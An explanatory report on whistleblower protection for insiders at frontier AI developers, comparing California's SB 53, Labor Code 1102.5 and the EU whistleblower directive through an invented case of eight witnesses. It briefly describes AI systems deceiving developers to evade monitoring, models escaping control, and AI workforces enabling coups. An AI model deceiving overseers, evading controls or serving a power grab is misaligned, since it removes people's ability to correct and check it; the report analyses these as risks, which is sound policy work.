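# Whistleblower protection at AI companies where only a few people can see what the company does

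## How whistleblower law works and why the number of witnesses matters

A whistleblower is someone who reports wrongdoing or danger they discovered through their work. Whistleblower laws forbid employers to punish people for reporting, and usually specify which authorities may receive the reports. These laws are useful because people who work at a company see much that regulators and the public don't. In the United States, Congress has tended to act after a scandal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) traces the Sarbanes-Oxley Act to the collapse of the energy company Enron, and the Dodd-Frank Act to the 2008 financial crisis. Legislators had large organisations in mind, where many people might handle the same false accounts and any of them might speak up.

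At companies that build the most capable AI systems, the number of humans who know what the company is doing could fall to a handful if AI systems do most of the work or if managers give only a few people access to a project. The law would then have to protect people in a group so small that their employer could easily name everyone in it.

### The four questions

Whether the law protects a particular person turns on who is reporting, about what, to whom, and what follows if the employer retaliates.

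Each whistleblower statute covers only certain classes of people. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers only government employees, so it does not protect an engineer at a private AI company. Some laws cover only a company's own employees, while others also cover contractors. Here, "insider" means anyone whose work gives them knowledge of the company's conduct, including directors and outside evaluators. That group is broader than the classes these laws cover, so an insider may know all about the company's conduct and still not be protected.

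Whistleblower law fits AI worst in the kinds of reports it protects. Most American state laws protect only reports that someone has broken the law, according to Sayidali and colleagues, and federal protections for private-sector workers generally cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud. Many of the dangers that worry AI researchers are not yet illegal. A different legal standard, "substantial and specific danger", protects warnings about serious hazards even when nobody has broken a law. The AI whistleblower bills pending in Congress would extend this standard to AI companies, and would protect workers who turn out to be mistaken as long as they reasonably believed the danger existed.

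Protection also depends on who receives the report. An internal channel is inside the company, such as a compliance office or a board committee, and an external channel leads to a public authority. Some laws protect reports made through either channel, while others cover only one. A person who goes straight to a journalist often has weaker protection or none. A report is a protected disclosure when the reporter, the subject and the recipient all meet the statute's conditions. If any of them does not, the reporter is usually unprotected, however serious the matter.

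Retaliation is dismissal, demotion, threats or other harm done to someone because of a protected disclosure. Most of the difficulty is in establishing that the disclosure was the reason. Sayidali and colleagues describe a case in which OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI gave an unrelated reason, which she denies, and an outsider has almost no way to establish which account is right.

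A reporter may hope to avoid that fight by staying unidentified. The recipient of an anonymous report does not know who made it, while the recipient of a confidential report knows but must keep the reporter's identity secret. Neither helps much when the contents reveal who made the report. If only four people have read a memo, even an unsigned report that quotes it narrows the possible sources to those four. The anonymity set is the group of people who could have made the report, as far as someone trying to identify the reporter can tell. Its size depends on how many people knew the information.

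### How a company comes to have few witnesses

One route is automation. The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and compiled the figures itself. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In the prospectus for its stock-market listing, Anthropic put Claude's share of code contributions in September 2026 above 90%. The two figures may not measure the same thing. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the prospectus does not define a "contribution", and that Anthropic concedes in it that no third party has verified several of its operating metrics. Anthropic also sells the coding tool whose output it is counting.

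Code is only part of the work, so Anthropic also rates its research and development as a whole on a scale devised by Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, with no human involved. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic says Claude is not fully autonomous in any area it measured.

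None of this has shrunk Anthropic so far. Infobae reports that it had 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, up from 940 at the end of 2024. The share of code that AI writes is also a poor guide to the number of witnesses, because an engineer who directs and reviews an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) still knows what the agent is for.

Automation already seems to change how much each person sees. In August about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, between five and six for every employee. An automatic monitor screens each action before the agent carries it out. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and about 50 of those, or one in 2,000, reach a human, by Mint's account. Anthropic built these systems to catch misbehaving agents, not to inform staff about what management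 is doing, but the figures give an idea of how much activity inside a developer no person ever reads.

Some Anthropic staff describe the same thing. Anthropic quotes one unnamed employee who recalls that colleagues used to ask each other for small favours, such as help getting a script to run, and that each favour created "a little mutual awareness". Claude now does those favours. Another employee writes of days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Two remarks selected by the company prove little about 5,300 people, but they do describe a plausible mechanism. People learn what other teams are doing largely by being asked to help, and someone who has lost track of their own project would make a poor witness to it.

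Anthropic expects the trend to go further. In the future it considers most likely, humans still set research directions and judge results while AI does most of the rest, and a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or more. Anthropic thinks progress might stall, but considers this unlikely.

Outsiders can check little of this. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its researchers. It concluded in November 2026 that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish's summary says METR also found that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic had redacted a lot of the report, which makes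 METR's work harder to check. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, had already described the evidence on automated AI research as almost entirely dependent on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. The forecast that a developer will have only a handful of human staff therefore relies heavily on what the companies themselves say.

A company with thousands of employees can also already reduce the number of witnesses to eight in an afternoon, by changing who has access to a project. It may have legitimate reasons, such as keeping a model's design from competitors or foreign intelligence services, or it may want fewer people to object. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) lists exclusive access by a few people among its main risk factors, and treats concentration within a leading AI project as a separate problem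 from concentration between projects. Developers do not generally publish how many people can see their most sensitive work, so outsiders can't tell how common such small groups are now.

### What large numbers allow

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. A day later, more than 1,200 had signed.

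Employees took little risk in signing the letter. Fortune (2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories, and the signatories disclosed nothing about their employers. When more than a thousand people sign a request, no single name stands out and no company can easily dismiss them all. By contrast, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", an open letter that employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published in June 2024, criticised the companies' confidentiality agreements and had 13 signatories, some of whom had already left their companies.

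Staff also have more bargaining power when there are more of them. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that employees' objections have a remarkable record of changing what AI companies do. One reason he gives is that the companies are afraid of losing the talent they need. A developer that relied on AI systems for most of its research would need fewer people, so it would be less afraid of losing them.

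Davidson and colleagues make the same point about political power, where far more is at stake. Even a dictator needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to run the government, and if enough of them refuse, they can stop a seizure of power. If AI systems could do those jobs, a small group or even one person could seize power without their cooperation. Davidson and colleagues consider heads of leading AI projects, heads of state and military officials the most likely to try this, and they think it could happen even in an established democracy.

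The argument Davidson and colleagues make about coups also applies to a much smaller matter, a developer quietly dropping its safety measures. The employee who can refuse to do something is usually also the one who can report it, so a company that no longer needs that employee's cooperation also loses a potential whistleblower. How much of this check disappears depends heavily on how developers build the AI systems that replace employees. Davidson and colleagues worry in particular about an AI workforce that is loyal only to an institution's leaders. AI systems that refused improper orders would preserve part of the check.

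Members of a small group may, however, be very hard to replace, and a resignation threat from one of eight people could carry more weight than a petition from hundreds. This applies only to the two or three whose judgement the company cannot do without. A small group leaves the rest more exposed, because they are easy to identify, monitor and bind by contract.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers on 1 October 2026 gives some idea of the first two, even in a large company. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, which relays reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that a September article about the design of a new model led OpenAI to look for a leak. Its security team called in the three researchers and asked them to unlock their personal phones, and the company then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging service.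 OpenAI says that they broke clear policies on sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces its statement that the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers deny breaking any rules. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports their fear that the affair has made colleagues less willing to disagree openly. Whichever side is right, a published article led OpenAI to three people, and the search would have been shorter if it had started with only eight possible sources.

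Monitoring gets easier in the same way, and automation creates more records to monitor. Anthropic produced its research index by analysing internal work records, including messages on Slack, the workplace chat service. It did this for measurement, and nothing suggests that it was looking for critics. But a company that can analyse its records on that scale could also read everything that eight people write at work.

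In 2024, the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares when he refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, as Sayidali and colleagues recount. Offering such terms to thousands of employees is expensive and hard to keep quiet, but a company could negotiate with eight people one at a time.

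### An invented case

The following case is invented. A developer has published a frontier framework, the document in which a large developer states how it manages catastrophic risk, as California's SB 53 requires. Inside the company it runs its most capable model with the safeguards in that framework switched off. No harm has yet occurred. The developer may have a hundred employees or several thousand, but only eight people can see what it is doing:

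- the chief executive
- two research leads
- the head of security
- a safety lead employed in California
- an engineer supplied by a contractor
- an employee in Dublin
- an outside evaluator

All eight know the same fact, but the law treats them differently. The engineer is employed by another firm, and the evaluator may not legally have an employer. The employee in Dublin can seek protection under Irish law, which implements the EU's whistleblower directive, but a colleague in San Francisco cannot. None of them can identify a victim, and depending on the statute, the developer may have broken a law or only a promise. If one of them uses an internal channel, the report will eventually reach the chief executive, who will know that it came from one of seven people.

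## Checking who and what California's SB 53 protects

SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, is California's law on the most powerful AI models. Chapter 25.1 of the state's Business and Professions Code requires the developers of those models to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. Sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the Labor Code protect some of their employees who report danger or a breach of chapter 25.1. An older rule, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees in every industry who report that someone has broken the law. The older rule is more useful to most employees at the invented developer, because SB 53 made it illegal for a large developer to break its own published safety promises.

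### Two kinds of report

Section 1102.5 applies to employees in any job. It forbids an employer to retaliate against an employee who reports what they have reasonable cause to believe violates a state or federal statute. Justia's *2021 California Code* (2021) lists who may receive the report: a government or law enforcement agency, someone with authority over the employee, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the violation. A notice for university staff, CSUDH's *Whistleblower Protection Act*, also covers reports of unsafe working conditions and breaches of local, state and federal regulations.

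The rule does not protect an employee who warns public authorities about a danger that breaks no law. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, describes this as a serious gap for AI.

Section 1107.1, which FindLaw reproduces, fills part of the gap by protecting a "covered employee" who has reasonable cause to believe that the developer is creating a "specific and substantial danger" to people's health or safety through a catastrophic risk, even if no one has broken a law. But a covered employee must be responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and the danger has to be enormous. Neither condition applies to an employee who can point to a broken law.

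### Why breaking the framework is enough

An AI company that ignores its own safety policy ordinarily breaks no law. A group of experts that Newsom convened made this point in June 2025, giving the example of a company that releases a model without following its own protocol. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing that September, quotes the passage.

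The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier framework. A developer that departs from its framework therefore violates a state statute, and section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports the violation. Section 1107.1, by its terms, also does not limit the right of employees who are not covered employees to report violations of chapter 25.1.

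Any California employee of the invented developer may therefore report that the safeguards are off without arguing that anyone is likely to die. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the framework promised the safeguards and that the company has switched them off. The promise is on the company's website, and the eight people can see whether the safeguards are off.

The statute requires the framework to describe how the developer reviews its safety measures before using a model extensively inside the company, and how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Most of the other publication duties begin only when the developer "deploys" a model, which the statute defines as making it available to a third party. A model used only inside the company needs no transparency report, so the framework may be the only public document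 that applies to it.

The same facts may reveal a second violation. A large developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. If the invented developer keeps telling customers or regulators that it follows the framework, the eight people know that this is false. LawAI points out that employees were never before protected for correcting such statements, although the protection covers only corrections made to the authorities or inside the company.

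This protection depends on what the framework commits the developer to. SB 53 lists the topics a framework must cover but sets no minimum standard for the commitments, so a developer could write one that leaves most decisions to management's discretion and is hard to breach. The developer can also change its framework, and has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version with a justification. Management might therefore claim that it switched the safeguards off under a version it had not yet published. Even so, an employee who relied on the published version would have a good argument that their belief was reasonable, and failing to publish the new version within 30 days would itself be a violation.

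### Which developers the law reaches

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large developers must publish and follow a framework. Smaller frontier developers must still report critical safety incidents, publish a basic report on each model they release, and tell the truth about catastrophic risk. Their employees can therefore report violations of those duties.

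On 26 January 2026 LawAI counted two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI qualified as large. Even then the count was a minimum, because SB 53 does not require developers to publish how much computing power they used, and outsiders often cannot tell which companies have used enough to qualify as frontier developers. San Francisco Public Press, a local news organisation, describes Anthropic as one of the large firms subject to the law. Anthropic wrote to the legislature supporting the bill as one of the developers it would govern, and named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as other frontier labs with similar safety practices.

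The January count is very likely too low by October 2026. The Assembly committee cites a projection that by 2026 some models would use roughly 100 times the computing power of models trained in 2023. Google, Microsoft and Meta meet the revenue test because the whole group's revenue counts, but it is uncertain whether each has trained a model above the threshold. The legislature seems to have recognized this difficulty, since it told the Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and to consider whether people outside the company can verify who meets them.

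SB 53's size test measures revenue and ignores headcount, so it can cover a company with few witnesses. A company like the one Anthropic forecasts, in which 100 people do the work of 10,000, could shed nearly all its staff and still count as a large developer. But the test would miss a well-funded developer that keeps its models to itself and sells little, because money from investors is not revenue. That developer would have no duty to publish a framework, so its employees would have no violations of one to report.

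The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations objected to the revenue test on different grounds. They argued that small companies can build dangerous models too, and cited the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Newsom's expert group had also cautioned against thresholds based on developer size. These critics are right that revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is, though for the purposes of this report it is a better test than headcount.

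### Warning of a danger that breaks no law

If the invented developer's framework turned out to promise very little, its employees would have to rely on the protection for warnings about catastrophic risk. That requires them to be covered employees, and the definition depends in turn on what counts as a critical safety incident. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the full text, gives four kinds in the Labor Code:

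- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or changing or stealing them, where this causes death, injury or damage to property
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

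It is unclear how many employees are responsible for the risk of such incidents. LawAI offers two readings. The broad one covers anyone who works on information security, since they guard against unauthorised access, and might include a substantial share of a company's staff. The narrow one covers only the safety team, or only those who deal with catastrophic risks. LawAI thinks the courts may have to decide. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* calls the definition unprecedented.

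Having fewer employees could broaden or narrow SB 53's coverage. In a very small team each person does several jobs, so more of them might have some responsibility for safety. But the definition covers only employees who hold that responsibility, so a company that handed its safety monitoring to AI systems could end up with only one or a few covered employees.

A covered employee must then have reasonable cause to believe there is a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft, or by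 evading the control of its developer or user.

The text of SB 53 protects covered employees who report a risk before any harm occurs. San Francisco Public Press reports that, apart from predictions of catastrophe, employees have protection only after harm has occurred, and its comparison table wrongly shows no protection for reports made before harm. Most of the critical safety incidents on the law's list do require harm, but that list determines who is a covered employee. Those employees may report a risk, which by definition has not yet come about. When the newspaper asked Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, about this, he said "I think it would be before or after".

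The thresholds are still high. A risk of 49 deaths does not qualify, as LawAI points out, and neither does a model that could kill hundreds of people through separate events at different times. The definition also excludes cyberattacks of any size that a human directs, though an employee who learned of one could report it as a crime under section 1102.5. LawAI also notes that an employee may be covered because their job is to prevent a model from killing someone, yet SB 53 does not protect them when they warn that it might kill only one person.

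Tracy Rosenberg of the privacy group Oakland Privacy told San Francisco Public Press that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to show that a risk was large enough. That overstates the legal standard, since reasonable cause to believe requires much less than proof, but a cautious employee might well share her worry. At the invented developer, the safety lead could use the company's own documents. A framework must set out the thresholds the company uses to identify models that could pose a catastrophic risk. If the company has found that its most capable model crosses one of them, the safety lead can cite that finding as grounds for believing that running the model without safeguards is dangerous.

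Employees could lose SB 53's protection altogether when their company works for the government. The law does not count lawful activity of the federal government as a catastrophic risk, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract or where federal law overrides it.

### Where a report can go

A covered employee may report to the Attorney General, to a federal authority, to a person with authority over them, or to another covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct the problem. They do not have to report to the company first. SB 53 does not define "federal authority," and LawAI doubts that it includes members of Congress. The list omits California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' own incident reports. However, any employee may report a violation of law to that office under section 1102.5 because it is a government agency.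 Neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 explicitly protects someone who goes to the press or the public, even if the danger is imminent.

A large developer must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. Every month, it must update the person who made the report on its investigation and what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors.

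An officer or director whom the report accuses of wrongdoing doesn't receive the quarterly update, but the others still do. If the report accused all of them, nobody would receive it. This exclusion offers limited protection because it applies only when the employee "has alleged wrongdoing by an officer or director". If the safety lead reported that the company had switched off its safeguards but didn't name the chief executive, the report would still be shared with the chief executive. Even if the safety lead did name the chief executive, nothing in the provision stops the people who run the channel from telling the chief executive informally, and SB 53 does not specify who those people must be. LawAI worries that a company could give the job to its own lawyers, who owe their duty to the company, or to an executive whom employees might want to report.

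An employee may submit a report through the internal channel if they believe it in good faith, but section 1107.1 protects them from retaliation only if they also had reasonable cause for the belief. LawAI points out that someone could therefore use the channel as the law intends and still have no claim under that section if the company found out who they were. With only eight possible sources, the company could realistically find out.

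### What the legislature took out

The first, simpler version of the whistleblower rules protected every employee of a developer, whether or not they worked on safety, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's April analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). By July the bill also covered contractors. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), records a separate clause for outside evaluators. This clause would have forbidden developers to use contracts or policies to stop firms that assess catastrophic risk, or those firms' employees, from reporting to the Attorney General, a federal authority or the developer itself.

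The legislature removed both in September. According to San Francisco Public Press, the text changed between 2 and 5 September. At a hearing on 11 September, the chair of the Assembly committee said the bill had come back because of substantial amendments (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025). The Assembly passed it the next day by 59 votes to 7, and the Senate agreed by 29 to 8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025).

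Outside red-teamers, who probe models for weaknesses, and outside auditors have no protection, according to the committee's September analysis. The same round of amendments removed independent audits that would have started in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty for developers from $10 million to $1 million. Developers would no longer have to publish their assessments of the risks from internal use, and would instead send confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services. Since the public will not see those assessments, it depends more on insiders to learn what a company does with an unreleased model, and fewer insiders now have protection.

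The final law lowered the threshold for catastrophic risk to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, from more than 100 in the July bill. But the July bill was broader in two other ways. It counted harm from a single "scheme, or course of conduct", which would have covered LawAI's example of many deaths in separate events, and it included models that merely helped with a cyberattack.

It is not clear who asked for the changes. Wiener told San Francisco Public Press that he could not recall the details, and his office declined to name the people involved. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, said that AI companies feared bad publicity and the loss of trade secrets, and that protecting too many people might lead to more unfair use of the protection. Trade secrets are a legitimate concern, but they seem a weak reason to exclude contractors from reporting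 to the Attorney General, who must already strongly consider trade secrets before passing a report on.

The bill's sponsors originally argued to the Senate committee that AI researchers are likely to be the first to know about a serious risk and that their contracts may forbid them to tell anyone. They contrasted AI with older industries, where a safety hazard usually breaks some regulation, so ordinary law protects whoever reports it. They also argued that an anonymous internal channel would let companies fix problems without involving the government, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft already had internal processes. Anthropic supported the bill partly because binding rules would stop competitors from cutting back on safety and disclosure to gain an advantage.

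The Chamber of Commerce and its allies replied that California's whistleblower law was already robust, and that it depends on illegality so that the standard is clear to everyone. They argued that "specific and substantial danger" is too subjective for research, where experts disagree about what is risky. Their objection has some force against protecting warnings about catastrophic risk, but much less against protecting reports that a developer has violated its framework, because the developer wrote those rules itself.

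Other critics thought the law protected too few people. The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, and Oakland Privacy had both backed earlier drafts and regretted that the bill was narrowed. San Francisco Public Press compared SB 53 with federal laws for aviation, cars and railways, and found that the federal laws all protect contractors as well as employees, and reports of safety hazards as well as violations. So Wiener's claim that SB 53 was the first law he knew of to protect reports of lawful but unsafe practices is weak evidence that the law is broad.

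New York's general whistleblower law, Labor Law section 740, is also broader. It protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety in any industry. LawAI notes that it covers contractors and that significant harm to even one person is enough. New York's AI law, the RAISE Act, originally included separate whistleblower protections, but the state decided to rely on the existing law instead. An engineer doing contract work for a developer in New York therefore has a protection they would lack in California.

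### Applying the law to the eight

The table assumes that the chief executive, the two research leads and the head of security work for the developer under California employment contracts, as the safety lead does.

| Person | Reporting that the company broke its framework | Warning of a catastrophic risk that breaks no law |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Protected as an employee | Possibly |
| Two research leads | Protected | Depends on their duties |
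| Head of security | Protected | Probably |
| Safety lead | Protected | Protected |
| Contractor's engineer | Not protected against the developer | Not protected |
| Employee in Dublin | Not under California law | Not under California law |
| Outside evaluator | Not protected against the developer | Not protected |

Five of the eight can report that the company broke its framework, but one of them is the chief executive, who is probably responsible for the breach. Only the safety lead can be confident of protection when warning of a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. The head of security has a good claim to protection because guarding model weights is part of managing critical safety incidents. The research leads would have to show that their jobs include managing such risks, and a company that wanted to exclude them could leave that work out of their job descriptions.

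The contractor's engineer has two arguments left. First, LawAI suggests that a court might treat someone who works full-time for one company on a long contract as its employee. Second, if the contracting firm employs the engineer in California, section 1102.5 binds that firm too, and the section does not seem to require that the employer committed the reported violation. The engineer might then have a claim if the contracting firm fired them for the report, but the developer could still end the contract.

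The outside evaluator hired to check the invented developer's safety would be in the weakest position, with less protection than the research leads whose work they check. Ganz and Koch argue in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that independent evaluators are the best placed to oversee models because they do not face the same conflicts of interest as staff. SB 53 does not protect an evaluator who takes a concern to the company's board or to a regulator, and a non-disclosure agreement can forbid the evaluator from doing either.

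### What the state can do with a report

If the safety lead reports to the Attorney General, that office, and no one else, can sue the developer for violating chapter 25.1. The penalty depends on how serious the violation is and cannot exceed $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of any large developer's annual revenue. The chapter provides only for this penalty, so the Attorney General would need another legal power to make the company switch the safeguards back on.

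The Attorney General can also pass a covered employee's report to the Governor, the Legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. If the reported danger breaks no law, the Attorney General may do nothing more than pass the report on. LawAI concludes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene without a violation, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. The safety lead would do better to report the company's violation of its framework as well as the danger, because the Attorney General can sue over the violation.

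The Office of Emergency Services has more information but less power. Large developers must send it summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours to an appropriate authority if lives are in imminent danger. The Office may also review incident reports from the public, but does not have to. LawAI finds that the Office has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour.

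Ganz and Koch are more hopeful. They argue that the Office could specify in detail what companies must assess, which would take some of the burden off employees. SB 53's text offers little support for this. It requires the Office to set up a way for developers to submit their summaries, but it lets developers propose the schedule and specifies almost nothing about what a summary must contain.

Both offices may lack staff who could understand a technical report. In a survey by Koch's organisation, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, every respondent from a frontier developer had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. The organisation supports people with such concerns, and those who answered may be unusually worried, but a unanimous answer is hard to dismiss. The Attorney General's office has announced that it is hiring an AI expert.

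Outsiders have little way of knowing whether any insider used these provisions in 2026. California's public records law does not apply to covered employees' reports. From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an anonymized, aggregated annual summary of the reports the office has reviewed. The summary will include only reports from covered employees under SB 53. If one of the research leads is not a covered employee and reports the broken framework under section 1102.5, the Attorney General has no duty to include that report.

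## Checking what the EU directive adds for staff of AI developers

California law does not protect the employee in Dublin, who has to rely on the Irish law that implements the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019). The directive requires each member state to pass a law that meets its minimum standards. It protects people who report breaches of EU law in areas such as financial services, product safety and data protection. Since 2 August 2026, it has also protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence.

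The directive protects far more kinds of insiders than SB 53 does, and it sometimes protects people who go to the press. But it only covers reports about breaches of EU law, which is a weakness in the invented case because it is unclear how far EU law applies to a model that a company uses only internally.

### Who the directive protects

Article 4 protects people who learned of a breach through their work, including employees, the self-employed, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees and anyone working under a contractor, subcontractor or supplier. It also protects job applicants who learned of a breach during recruitment, and former staff. Protection extends to colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of the report, and to "facilitators", who help the reporter in confidence. In their guide to the directive, Santeri Koivula of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit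 that works on AI risk, and Karl Koch of the AI Whistleblower Initiative point out that only individuals count as facilitators, so an organisation that supports whistleblowers does not.

If the contractor's engineer and the outside evaluator worked in Dublin, both would have the protection that California's legislature removed from SB 53. The directive also forbids kinds of retaliation that people who are not employees can face, including ending a contract for services early, failing to renew a temporary contract, and blacklisting someone across an industry.

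### What a reporter has to believe

To be protected, reporters must have reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true and falls within the directive's scope. They keep their protection if they turn out to be wrong about either. A reasonable suspicion is enough, whether of a breach that has happened or is very likely to happen, or of an attempt to conceal one. Member states must penalise anyone who knowingly reports false information.

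The directive's definition of a breach includes conduct that defeats the purpose of an EU rule, so a company may commit a breach even if it follows the letter of the law. But the directive has no equivalent of "substantial and specific danger". It does not protect an employee who warns of a serious hazard that neither breaks nor undermines any EU rule, although a member state may choose to do so. In this respect the directive is closer to California's section 1102.5 than to SB 53's protection for warnings of catastrophic risk.

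### Reporting inside, outside and in public

Member states must encourage people to use an internal channel first, where the company can deal with the breach effectively and the reporter believes there is no risk of retaliation. But Article 10 lets anyone go straight to a public authority. The authority must normally acknowledge the report within seven days and give feedback within three months, or six if it can justify the delay. If it lacks the power to deal with the breach, it must pass the report to an authority that has that power and tell the reporter.

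Article 15 also protects people who make their information public, in any of these situations:

- They reported to an authority, whether or not they reported internally first, and nobody took appropriate action in time.
- They have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because it risks irreversible damage.
- They have reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or achieve little, for example because the authority is colluding with the company or someone may destroy the evidence.

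Koivula and Koch describe the first route as open to someone who has reported only internally, but the directive's text requires an external report. An employee who complained to management, waited three months and then called a journalist would have to rely on one of the other two routes.

The second route could help the employee in Dublin. A risk of irreversible damage can exist before any damage occurs, and running the most capable model without its safeguards is arguably such a risk. But a court might find that the danger was not imminent and that a regulator still had time to act. Internal documents describing what the model could do without the safeguards would strengthen the employee's case.

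Koivula and Koch report that member states have also implemented the rules on public disclosure differently, often treating such disclosure as a last resort. Article 15 does not apply when someone goes directly to the press under a national law on freedom of expression. Even so, people who go to the press have more protection under the directive than under California law.

### How the AI Act came within the directive

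An annex to the directive lists the EU laws whose breaches people may report. The consolidated version of December 2024 does not include the AI Act. Instead, Article 87 of the AI Act links the two laws, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*: "Directive (EU) 2019/1937 shall apply to the reporting of infringements of this Regulation".

The AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), takes effect in stages, with 2 August 2026 as its general date of application. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* quotes the European Commission, the EU's executive, as saying that protection against retaliation would cover reports about the AI Act only from that date. People who report earlier could be protected if the same conduct also breached a law the directive already covers, such as one on product safety or privacy.

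The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) disagreed with the Commission about when the directive began to cover the AI Act. Its *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) argues that the AI Act is a product safety law, so the directive covered it all along. The disagreement no longer affects new reports, but how it is resolved could still decide a claim by someone whose employer retaliated in the spring of 2026.

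For developers of powerful models, the most relevant duties are those that apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, these include evaluating the model, assessing and mitigating systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and maintaining cybersecurity. Koivula and Koch give the example of an employee who reports that such a model is inadequately protected against cyberattacks.

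Some duties under the AI Act do not yet apply. Companies that put a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act to postpone the main duties for "high-risk" AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. An employee who reports a company today for ignoring one of these duties may not be reporting a breach, so they need to check when the duty takes effect.

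### A developer with fewer than 50 workers

Article 8 requires private companies to set up an internal reporting channel only if they have 50 or more workers. Only people count toward this threshold, so a developer that replaces staff with AI systems could fall below it while becoming more powerful. The 100-person company in Anthropic's forecast would still have to provide a channel.

Large companies can fall below the threshold too, because Article 8 applies to each "legal entity". If the employee in Dublin works for an Irish subsidiary with 30 staff, the subsidiary may not need a channel, however many people its American parent employs. SB 53's revenue test, by contrast, includes the revenue of a company's affiliates.

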